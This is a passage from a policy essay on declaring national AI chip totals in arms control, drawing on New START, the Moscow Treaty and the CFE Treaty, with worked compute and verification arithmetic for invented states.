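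Nuclear history gives some support to starting with totals. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that IAEA inspections at first covered only research reactors. But after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the agency could quickly adopt only the improvements its existing powers allowed. New rights to look for undeclared facilities needed each state's ratification, which took years longer, and some states still haven't accepted them. States that start with totals would therefore be wise to write into the first agreement a procedure for requesting site data later.

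## The case for declaring nothing

Some critics want Halvia to withhold its total as well as its list of sites. They argue that arms controllers can't usefully count AI computing power, and that a count would help a rival too much. It is hard to hold both views about the same figure, though a number that means little on its own can still be valuable to a rival with good intelligence.

### Chips are not missiles

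Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In their view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over what goes into it: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. A model that drafts a legal brief in the morning can help with a phishing campaign by noon, and an inspector would find the same inventory both times. (They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.)

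They are right about the models, and this is a serious problem for any treaty that bans particular uses. It is a much smaller problem for a declared total, which leaves out missions anyway. Nobody would read Halvia's 40,000 H100-equivalents as a claim about what the machines were doing at a particular time.

A count can also be informative when the things counted are not weapons. Foreign readers learn something from the yearly total for American intelligence spending, even though money has more uses than any chip. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual use to some degree. Daley draws on their work to ask how easily outsiders can tell military from civil uses and how closely the two are mixed. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A cluster of thousands of AI chips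 falls in between, because it is easy to see but could be doing almost anything.

This mixing does make a military total a poor guide to wartime strength. Suppose Halvia's armed forces and agencies hold 40,000 H100-equivalents and its commercial clouds hold 400,000. In a crisis the government could take over the commercial machines, which the declared figure would leave out. Military aircraft posed the same problem between the world wars. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that the United States ruled out direct limits on them because nobody could verify where the civil aircraft industry ended and the military one began. A declaration without a limit avoids that difficulty, since Halvia has not promised to stay at 40,000, but its readers would still have to take the other 400,000 into account.

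Dodge and Hochberg add that GPU-hours, the hours for which AI chips run, are not open to inspections or ceilings. But GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by running time, and chips can be counted. Their own policy depends on this, because they want strict export controls on hardware, cloud access and even chips already abroad, which officials can't enforce without some idea of who holds how many. To show how poorly current controls work, they cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over the destination of Nvidia servers, and at least 11 Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. These examples are good evidence that counting is hard, but they weaken the case for export controls as much as the case for declarations.

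### A rival that lies

Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that the United States would obey an agreement because the rule of law backs its treaties, and that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

Under a cap, cheating of this kind could be disastrous for the honest side, which would hold back while its rival built. Without a cap, neither side gives up any chips, and the United States would lose only information, by handing over a true figure and perhaps getting a false one in return. Dodge and Hochberg similarly complain that unscrupulous adversaries learned more from past treaties than the states that complied. This part of their argument does apply to a bare total, and is a good reason not to exchange figures that nobody can check.

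The loss might be small, however. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials in the Cold War believed their country's openness already put them at a disadvantage, which is why they favoured cooperative monitoring and the Soviet Union resisted it. An open state gives up less by publishing because its rivals already know much of what it would declare. This applies more to commercial data centres than to intelligence agencies, which are secretive everywhere.

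Versailles is also an awkward example, because the other powers failed at enforcement and more secrecy would not have helped them. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, they knew about the German violations but lacked the will to act. Coe and Vaynman add that both the British and the French thought the intrusive supervision of Germany had worked while it lasted.

Recent diplomacy doesn't fit the prediction very well either. Dodge and Hochberg say China strongly favors arms control on AI because it plans to cheat and would gain from slowing everyone else down. A government with that plan had little to lose by signing the non-binding declaration on military AI in February 2026, but China declined. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that a declaration without limits would not have slowed the United States.

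### When the quantity is the secret

Coe and Vaynman ask why deals to limit arms races are rare, given that arms races are expensive and rivals should usually prefer a deal. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors see everything. States refuse because the inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. A deal needs enough openness to give the watcher some minimum chance of detecting cheating, or the first state will cheat. But with too much openness, the watcher learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than that limit allows, the two states can't agree.

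Invented numbers can illustrate the minimum. Suppose a secret attempt to arm costs 1, has a 20% chance of success and is worth 20 if it succeeds. On average, the state gains 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 by trying. The deal is worth 5 to the state. It loses that 5 if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapons, or if the watcher detects a failed attempt. If the chance of detecting a failed attempt is t, the expected loss is 5 × (0.2 + 0.8t), which reaches 3 when t is 0.5. The watcher therefore needs at least a 50% chance of detection. If monitoring with more than a 40% chance of detection would expose too much, no deal is possible.

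Better procedures can raise that maximum. The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. During the negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. It then proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit this change with making the treaty possible.

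If Halvia makes a declaration without accepting a limit, it has made no promise about its arms that its neighbour needs to check, so there is no minimum it must reveal. But it also saves nothing on arms, so it gets less in return for whatever the figure reveals, which can be a lot. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness, and warn that rivals may use them to infer facts that the state has not disclosed.

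Their closest historical parallel is from 1932, when the British Admiralty warned that inspections might disclose its stocks of war material, some of which had fallen dangerously low. Britain could accept these shortages only as long as other countries didn't know about them. If they found out about the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty called it, France might stop believing Britain's guarantee against a German attack. Publishing total stocks would have revealed the shortages as surely as inspections. Halvia would be in the same position if its allies were relying on it to have 100,000 H100-equivalents.

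### Three Halvian totals

George Tenet, the CIA director, made the same argument about the intelligence budget in April 1999. He told a court that releasing the budget request could show foreign governments how the United States assessed its own intelligence capabilities and weaknesses, Mother Jones (1999) reported. The totals for 1997 and 1998 were already public, at $26.6 billion and $26.7 billion according to History News Network. The court deferred to Tenet's judgement that a third consecutive year would provide "too much trend information", according to a later court filing that quotes the 1999 ruling and was published by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States now publishes yearly figures, and the series is much longer than the one Tenet wanted to prevent.

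Three years of Halvian declarations show what a trend can reveal:

| Count on 1 January | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (chips) | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Domestic chip A (chips) | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Imported chip B (chips) | 4,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| **Total (H100-equivalents)** | **40,000** | **44,000** | **80,000** |
| Northern region | 18,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
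| Central region | 15,000 | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| Southern region | 7,000 | 7,000 | 43,000 |

A rival learns only the size of Halvia's compute stock from the first total. It can infer slow growth of 10% a year from the second, and it learns from the third that Halvia nearly doubled its capacity during 2028.

The chip types reveal more, because all the growth came from imported chip B while the stock of domestic chip A didn't change. Perhaps Halvia's own factories are in trouble, or its army doesn't want their chips. Either way, a rival with influence over exports of chip B now knows how to stop Halvia's expansion.

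The regional totals show that all 36,000 H100-equivalents added in 2028 went to the south, so an analyst could search satellite images of that region alone for new substations and cooling equipment. At the earlier ratio of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, the new machines would need about 36 megawatts, or less if chip B is more efficient. Reporting the south and the centre together would hide their location only slightly better, because the combined total would still rise from 24,000 to 60,000, which rules out the north.

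The rival could also be wrong about all of this. Halvia might have started counting rented machines, or the defence ministry might have taken over a civilian research centre.

The rival would turn to other evidence to settle such doubts. Daley warns that even narrow compliance data can be revealing when analysts combine it with power consumption, satellite imagery, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements. A series of aggregate reports on chip use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computers are. Yearly stock figures would reveal less, but rivals can store them and analyse them again with better AI, so Halvia would have to consider what others might infer in 2037 from its 2027 declaration.

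Better analysis makes hidden activity easier to detect, but it also makes honest declarations more revealing. Daley describes a loop in which a state releases less data because it fears what a rival could infer from it, the rival becomes less sure of the state's compliance and demands more access, and that demand increases the state's fear. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

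Neither Daley nor Coe and Vaynman conclude that states should declare nothing. Daley wants "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate what others need to check from everything else, and let the inspected state verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits it is still conjecture that this can work against a determined government.

### What governments do now

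The EU AI Act's *Article 2 Scope* excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. The exclusion remains after the 2026 amendments. *Recital 24* justifies it by the EU's founding treaty and by the role of public international law in defence. The boundary is not always clear, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points to the difficulty of telling national security from public security.

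The Council of Europe (2024) similarly excluded national defence from its convention on AI, human rights and democracy. Parties also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions.

Neither text deals with reporting computing power, so they are only indirect evidence of how governments would react to a totals declaration. The EU's rules on the energy use of data centres are closer. Operators must report every year if their computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for a few hundred H100s, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's trade association, EUDCA. *Directive (EU) 2023/1791 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) makes the resulting database public only "on an aggregated level". The EU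 has adopted something like totals-only publication for civilian data centres. But the directive exempts sites used for defence, so military computers needn't be included even in the totals.

In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China refused to sign a declaration that called for much less than a total. The text, from a series of summits on responsible military AI called REAIM, invites states to share information on their policies and oversight "where consistent with national security" and to consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, but it doesn't call for them to report computing power. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the summit. Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, still without the United States or China. The United States, unlike China, had endorsed an earlier REAIM blueprint, according to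 Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

Governments had reasons other than secrecy to hold back from the joint declaration on military AI use. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported from the summit that tensions between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant. Capacity reported that the Dutch defence minister described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible use of AI but fear falling behind. A state could refuse to sign the declaration for either reason and still be willing to exchange figures privately with one rival.

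### Ways to give away less

Halvia could reduce the leak and still declare its compute. The easiest step would be to leave out the chip types and publish only H100-equivalents. This would hide its dependence on imported chip B, but readers could no longer check the conversion.

It could also publish late. If the 2029 count came out in 2031, a rival would learn about the purchase of chip B too late to block it, and Halvia's neighbour would learn about it too late to respond.

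Rounding would hide small changes and leave large ones visible. Rounded to the nearest 20,000, Halvia's three totals become 40,000, 40,000 and 80,000. The neighbour would still see the doubling, which is probably what it cares about most. But a rounded figure is harder to disprove. A declaration of 40,000 would be true for any holding from 30,000 to 50,000, so the neighbour would have to find more than 50,000 to expose a lie. Rounding can also cause false alarms, since growth from 49,000 to 51,000 would look like a jump from 40,000 to 60,000.

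Wide ranges have the same drawbacks to a greater degree. If Halvia reported only that it held between 25,000 and 50,000, it could almost double its stock without changing its declaration.

A confidential exchange would keep the figures from third countries and from allies who might be alarmed by a low total, but the rival would still see them. Lying would also be safer, because independent researchers and Halvian insiders could not compare the declared figure with what they know.

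Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees the sensitive information and reveals only whether a state is complying. Halvia has no limit to comply with, so it and its neighbour would have to agree on another question for the third party to answer, such as whether Halvia's total had grown by more than half in a year. The answer would be no for 2027 and yes for 2028, which would warn the neighbour without showing it the table. But both states would have to trust the third party, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq. Cryptography might eventually reduce the need for such trust.

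### How others interpret silence

Refusing to declare can be dangerous too. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

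But Iraq was under unusual suspicion because it was subject to a ban and had hidden weapons programmes before. Halvia would break no rule by keeping its total secret, and its silence would look normal as long as other states did the same. Suspicion would grow if several of its rivals began to publish their totals.

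## What stood behind the totals in New START and other arms treaties

New START is a good precedent for a government that wants to publish totals rather than say nothing, but it offers little support for giving a rival government only totals. From 2011 to 2026, the treaty capped three totals for American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, meaning those of intercontinental range. The two governments also told each other where the weapons were based, gave every missile and bomber its own identifier, and let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles.

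### The three limits

The treaty's text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, gave both countries seven years, until February 2018, to get below these limits:

| Limit | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 1,550 | Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber |
| 700 | Deployed land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers |
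| 800 | Launchers for those missiles, and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not |

A missile counted as deployed if it was in a working launcher, so the first two limits covered weapons that were more or less ready for use. The limit of 800 made it harder for either side to store spare launchers and load them quickly, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, so even accurate totals left out a large part of both arsenals.

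Within New START's limits, each country could choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers. Halvia would want similar freedom to hold many slow chips or a few fast ones. But New START still required each country to report the mix it had chosen.

### Why a bomber counted as one warhead

Governments can compare totals only if they agree on how to count. New START counted the warheads mounted on each deployed missile. Under the same rule, every bomber would have counted as zero, because neither country routinely kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers. But the bombers could still deliver weapons stored at or near their bases. The negotiators settled on one warhead per bomber, and American officials defended this low figure by arguing that bombers are too slow for a first strike.

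Suppose a country has 1,490 warheads on missiles and 60 bombers, with ten weapons available for each bomber. Because each bomber counts as one warhead, the country would declare 1,550 warheads, the treaty limit, but could deliver 2,090. Critics focused on this rule. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* disputed claims that the treaty cut warheads by a third. A country already down to 1,700 would have to remove only 150, or less than 9%, and with the bomber rule it might not have to remove any.

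Earlier treaties counted warheads differently from New START. START I (1991) assigned a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a type, so a missile carrying three warheads counted as eight if its type was assigned eight. New START would have counted three. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, each country used its own method to decide which of its warheads were deployed.

Halvia faces a similar choice about a commercial data centre that its army uses at night. It could count every chip in full, as START I would have done, or only the share the army uses. Counting in full would overstate the army's computing power but would be easier to check, because inspectors wouldn't have to find out who used the machines and when. START I's inspections were easier for the same reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that START I's inspectors only had to confirm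 that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type, whereas New START's inspectors had to check the actual number.

### What each side told the other

Within 45 days of New START taking effect, the United States and Russia exchanged databases giving the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of the weapons and facilities it covered. They exchanged updated versions every six months. The database assigned each weapon to a base, so a bomber visiting another airfield was still listed at its home base.

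Under START I, both governments had already exchanged figures for each base, along with coordinates and site plans. *The Benefits and Challenges of Active Monitoring* (Brotz, Fernandez and DeLand, 2013) describes New START's verification methods as essentially the same as START's. Each side used its own satellites and other intelligence, received declarations and notifications from the other, and sent inspectors to check them.

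Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, which the owner applied with its own technology and could never change. If a missile travelled in a canister, the canister carried the same identifier. The owner gave the other side a list of these identifiers, and inspectors could read them on site.

Notifications kept the database current between updates. When a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed, and their country had five days to report the change. Each country also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which helped the other side's satellites track it. By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or about six a day.

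The public saw much less. Either government could publish the three totals for both countries, and each could release data about its own forces. But they had to keep coordinates, identifiers and site diagrams confidential unless both agreed otherwise.

| Information | Who received it | Halvian equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The three totals | Anyone, once either country published them | National total |
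| Weapons and facilities at each base | The other country | Site register |
| Coordinates, site diagrams and identifiers | The other country, in confidence | Addresses, floor plans and serial numbers |
| Warheads on one chosen missile | The other country's inspectors | Chips in one hall |
| Warhead designs and targets | Nobody outside the owner's government | Models, data and missions |

New START required more than totals, although its published figures alone could have suggested otherwise. A totals-only declaration of AI chips would give Halvia's rival just the first row.

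As the last row shows, New START did not require either country to tell the other where its missiles were aimed, even though both listed their bases. Leaving out missions was easier for missiles than it would be for AI, because everyone already knows roughly what a missile silo is for.

The treaty also let each side keep the locations of weapons secret where their survival depended on it. Russia's mobile launchers had declared bases, but the treaty did not limit where crews could drive them in the field. American officials accepted this because launchers that can survive an attack make a first strike less tempting. Submarines likewise had declared home ports but secret patrol areas, whereas a data centre cannot move to avoid being found.

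### A Type One inspection

Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair facilities. Type Two teams could also confirm that the other side had destroyed or converted a weapon, or visit a closed facility to make sure it was still out of use.

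The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the steps of an inspection. American inspectors checking a Russian base with missiles in silos could announce their trip as little as 32 hours ahead, and they named the base only after landing. Russia then had one hour to freeze the site. From that point, no missile could leave, closed silo doors had to stay closed, and nobody could start adding or removing warheads.

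At the base, the Russian escorts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and checked that they were at the right silo by comparing its position with the coordinates in the database. They measured the position with a satellite receiver that Russia supplied and the Americans had tested and sealed in advance. The reading had to match the database to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres north to south.

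The inspectors watched the silo door open, normally from no more than 50 metres away. If the crew removed the front section, which holds the warheads, the inspectors could follow the vehicle that carried it and look inside for spare warheads. The crew could then prepare the front section out of sight, in a room the inspectors had searched and whose exits they watched or sealed.

Russia could put a hard or soft cover over each warhead, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look, from no more than five metres away. If the escorts had declared three warheads, the inspectors needed to see three covered warheads and no more.

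Suppose the inspectors saw a fourth object, which the escorts said was a decoy. The escorts had to satisfy them that it wasn't nuclear, and could use a neutron detector to do so. They first measured the background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile. If they then moved the object away from the missile to measure it, the reading could be no higher than the background count plus four times the square root of that count. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. Natural radiation counts usually vary by about the square root of their average, so a harmless object would very rarely exceed the limit by chance. The escorts could also measure the object in place, using shields to keep neutrons from the real warheads out of the detector, so that the inspectors got a reading for the suspected decoy but not for a warhead.

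In arms control, "managed access" means an inspection in which the host hides agreed items while visitors check agreed facts. Halvia could do something similar in a data hall by covering screens, labels and cables while inspectors counted servers, but the inspectors would first have to know where the hall was.

### Why ten visits were worth having

With ten Type One inspections a year, inspectors could check the warheads on only a small fraction of several hundred missiles. Suppose a country with 500 missiles secretly put extra warheads on 50 of them. Ten random picks would miss all 50 about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so inspectors would have a 65% chance of catching the violation in the first year and an 88% chance within two years. The real chance of detection was somewhat lower, because inspectors couldn't choose a missile on a submarine at sea.

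This worked because the host had to declare a number for each missile before the inspectors chose one. If they found five warheads on a missile declared to have three, they had evidence of a false declaration. If the host had declared only a national total of 1,550, the same discovery would not have shown that the total was false, because other missiles might have carried fewer. Inspectors would have had to open almost every missile to refute the total. Checking a declared total of chips against the cluster in the Halvian valley raises the same problem.

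### The Moscow Treaty

The Moscow Treaty came much closer to relying on a bare total. In 2002 the American and Russian presidents agreed that each country would have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. The treaty had no inspections of its own and no agreed method of counting. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty*, neither side had to destroy the warheads it removed, and either could withdraw on three months' notice. American officials told the Senate that the lenient exit terms gave each side more flexibility to respond to unforeseen events, according to an analysis published by the Arms Control Association.

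The lack of inspections mattered less while START I was in force, because its inspectors and databases covered many of the same weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011) notes that START's monitoring provisions helped verify the Moscow Treaty. But START I expired in December 2009 and New START did not take effect until February 2011, so for 14 months the two countries had a limit on warheads but no treaty inspections to verify it.

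The Congressional Research Service cited official and unofficial reports that both countries had carried out the Moscow Treaty smoothly. They had even skipped some planned consultations because they had so little to discuss. This is probably the best evidence from nuclear arms control that a total can be useful without many supporting provisions.

It is still weak evidence for an AI agreement. Both countries were reducing their arsenals, and for part of the gap they were negotiating a new treaty with full inspections. Two states racing to build AI would have a stronger motive to cheat. The Moscow Treaty also set a limit without obliging either country to publish its count, and New Paradigms Forum complained that the actual numbers were still classified when New START was signed. Halvia would declare its total but wouldn't accept a limit on it.

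### Regional ceilings in Europe

The closest precedent for regional totals of computing power is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also limited armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Lower ceilings applied to particular zones within that area. In the central zone, which included Germany and Poland, each alliance could have only 7,500 tanks in active units. The aim was to stop either side from massing forces for a surprise attack.

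Here too, the parties exchanged much more than totals. Every year each state reported its equipment unit by unit, with the location of each unit, and foreign inspectors visited to check. A supporter of regional totals might still like this model, because the ceilings left each alliance free to decide where in a zone to station its tanks.

The zonal ceilings covered only ground equipment. Aircraft and helicopters counted towards the total for the whole area, because they could fly from one zone to another in hours. Computing power is even more mobile, because a Halvian officer in the north can run a job on chips in the south without moving any hardware. Regional totals would therefore show where the machines are, but not which forces use them.

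Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings didn't apply. It then transferred three army divisions to its navy and claimed that their equipment no longer counted. Other governments objected, and the dispute delayed ratification until Moscow agreed in 1991 to count the equipment. Halvia could do the same with chips by renting capacity abroad or by transferring a cluster from the defence ministry to a civilian institute. Foreign governments detected the transfer to the navy because they had data on individual divisions, whereas a regional total would only have shown a lower number.

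Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023. NATO members then suspended the treaty too.

### When the data stopped

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. They continued to exchange data for a time, and in September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the treaty's limit.

On 21 February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. It stopped supplying data, and the United States later withheld its own data and notifications in response. In May 2023, the United States nevertheless published its three totals, including 1,419 warheads. This was close to a totals-only declaration, and Russia didn't publish one in return.

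The United States could still watch silos, airfields and submarine bases by satellite, but it couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried. State Department officials reported in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but they could not determine whether it had complied without data and inspections. Russia's last declaration was one warhead below the limit, so adding two would have exceeded it.

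New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Its last three years support a limited case for totals. Russia stopped exchanging data but still promised to respect the limits, probably because it gave up so little by promising. American officials could still watch missiles and submarines closely enough to rule out a very large violation. Similar precision might satisfy Halvia's neighbour if it only wants to know whether Halvia has 40,000 H100-equivalents or 200,000. But the Americans had more than a decade of site data to compare with their satellite images, and Halvia's neighbour would start with none.

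### How chips differ from missiles

New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Halvia alone has 48,000 AI chips, and Epoch AI counts about 20 million of the leading types worldwide. Officials can keep a file on every missile, but they would need an automated system to do the same for chips.

Chips also have much shorter working lives than missiles and bombers. The treaty's list of existing weapons includes the Minuteman III missile, which entered service in 1970, and the B-52H bomber, built in the early 1960s. The H100 came out in 2022 and already has faster successors. If Halvia replaced its chips every five years, it would install 9,600 and retire 9,600 each year. Reporting each change separately would take more than 50 notifications a day, compared with about six a day for the United States and Russia combined. Halvia could report chips in batches, but individual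 chips would then be harder to track.

Ballistic missiles have few other uses, whereas a state can reassign chips by changing their software. New START had a small version of this problem with bombers, which can carry nuclear or ordinary weapons. Within any one type, satellites or visiting inspectors had to be able to tell bombers equipped for nuclear weapons from the others. The two kinds could not share an air base unless both countries agreed. Converting a bomber took physical work that the other side could inspect, whereas a ministry could move 5,000 chips out of the military total by signing a form.

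Inspectors could count warheads fairly easily under New START because the treaty counted only those mounted on missiles, which are large and whose locations the inspectors knew. Brotz and colleagues expected that a treaty covering all warheads, including those in storage, would be much harder to verify, because satellites can't easily see individual warheads. Verifying it through inspections alone would probably take more visits to more places.

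One proposal would reduce the number of inspection visits by fitting stored warheads with electronic tags and seals. Each site would send the readings to a national centre, which would review them, remove sensitive details if necessary and pass the rest to the other country. This would keep some secrets, but the other country would still choose sites and warheads to inspect.

Experience with nuclear treaties suggests that counting chips would require more access to sites than New START did, because chips are smaller than warheads. Large clusters are an exception, since they are easier to find than a warhead in a bunker.

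That visibility also affects how willing states are to list their sites. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange coordinates, they could already see most of each other's silos from space, so the lists revealed little. Those exchanges show that rivals will declare sites the other side has already found. Halvia's smaller clusters may be unknown to its neighbour, so New START gives little reason to expect Halvia to list them.

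## What a national total can and cannot limit

A country can fire each missile only once, so a cap on missiles also limits the size of the attack it could launch. An AI chip can run continuously for years. The effect of a cap on chips therefore depends on how fast the chips are, how well their owner uses them and for how long.

### From chips to work

The formula is short:

work done (in FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

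Peak speed is the maker's rating of how many operations per second a chip can perform on numbers of a given length. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Time is how long the job runs, in seconds.

Suppose that Corvia, an invented state larger than Halvia, declares 200,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At the 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, which they call realistic but optimistic, each chip delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

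200,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to 9 × 10^26 at 30% utilisation, or to 8 × 10^26 with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast. Corvia would declare 200,000 in every case.

Corvia could spend those 90 days in very different ways:

| Use of all 200,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days | What Corvia gets |
|---|---|
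| One training run | A run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Many smaller runs | About 500 models the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of 2024 |
| Running an existing model | Up to 8 quadrillion tokens (fragments of words) |

The single run would use about three times as much compute as the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 as the largest known, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The last row assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. The real output would be much lower, because memory often limits how fast chips can run a finished model.

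The declared total doesn't show which of these Corvia has chosen, and the choice can change from week to week. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network of data centres built so that the same chips can switch between training a new model, refining an old one and generating synthetic data. Guessing from what others do wouldn't help much either, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

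### How small a cap would have to be

Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips a state would need to finish a given training run in a given time. A cap below that number makes the run impossible within that time.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish within a year | Time Corvia's 200,000 would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 32 | 83 minutes |
| 10^25 | 320 | 14 hours |
| 10^26 | 3,200 | 6 days |
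| 10^27 | 32,000 | 58 days |
| 10^28 | 320,000 | 19 months |

A national total alone could enforce the draft treaty's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP only if it limited each country to about 32 chips, the number in four ordinary servers. Hospitals, weather services and armies would then lose almost all the AI they now run.

A national total does even less to limit further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are free to download. The draft therefore sets a lower cap on further training of such models, 10^23 FLOP, which three chips could reach in a year.

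A cap on totals can replace a limit on training runs only if the forbidden run would occupy nearly the whole permitted fleet for as long as the state is willing to wait. A cap of 200,000 would meet this condition for runs above about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the most that Corvia could do in a year at half of peak speed. That is about 13 times the compute used to train Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a 13-fold increase takes about a year and a half. The cap would therefore not stop Corvia from repeating what companies have already done, but it could prevent Corvia from carrying out the largest runs of the next few years.

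### Better algorithms

Even that would hold only for a while, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. Suppose negotiators decide that a model trained today with 10^27 FLOP is too dangerous, and set the cap at 32,000 chips to rule it out. To prevent the training of an equally capable model later, they would have to lower the cap to about 10,600 after one year, 3,500 after two and 1,200 after three. Few governments would sign a treaty that cut the number of chips they were allowed by two-thirds every year.

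Steady progress gives some warning, so Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps. One such jump was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by the same estimate cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Because of this risk, their draft restricts research into better training methods. A totals-only declaration does not restrict such research, so a cap based on it would need regular revision by people who know what the latest algorithms can do.

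The drift is even faster for running models than for training them. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that comes from cheaper chips, but a large part comes from smaller and better models that run on the same hardware. Corvia's intelligence agency could therefore read many more intercepted messages each year without adding a chip.

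A fixed cap does become tighter in one respect as the world stock of chips grows. Corvia's 200,000 H100-equivalents are about 1.3% of the world stock of 15 million given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If that stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, roughly its recent pace, Corvia's share will fall to 0.5%. Its models would keep improving but fall further behind the best. That might satisfy a rival that fears losing the lead, but it should not satisfy anyone who fears a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen.

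### Which unit to cap

Negotiators could write the cap in chips, in H100-equivalents or in megawatts. A single refit shows how far these can diverge. Suppose that Corvia's fleet consists entirely of H100s. Facilities draw roughly twice the power of the chips inside them, according to Epoch AI, so Corvia's would need about 280 megawatts. (At the ratio of one megawatt per thousand H100-equivalents used for Halvia, they would need only 200, so even this first conversion is uncertain.)

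Corvia then replaces the H100s with GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip, without enlarging its power supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* allows 10 gigawatts for about 3.7 million of these chips, and each is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At that ratio, 280 megawatts can supply about 104,000 of them.

| | Before the refit | After the refit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
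| Chips | 200,000 | 104,000 | −48% |
| Power | 280 MW | 280 MW | none |
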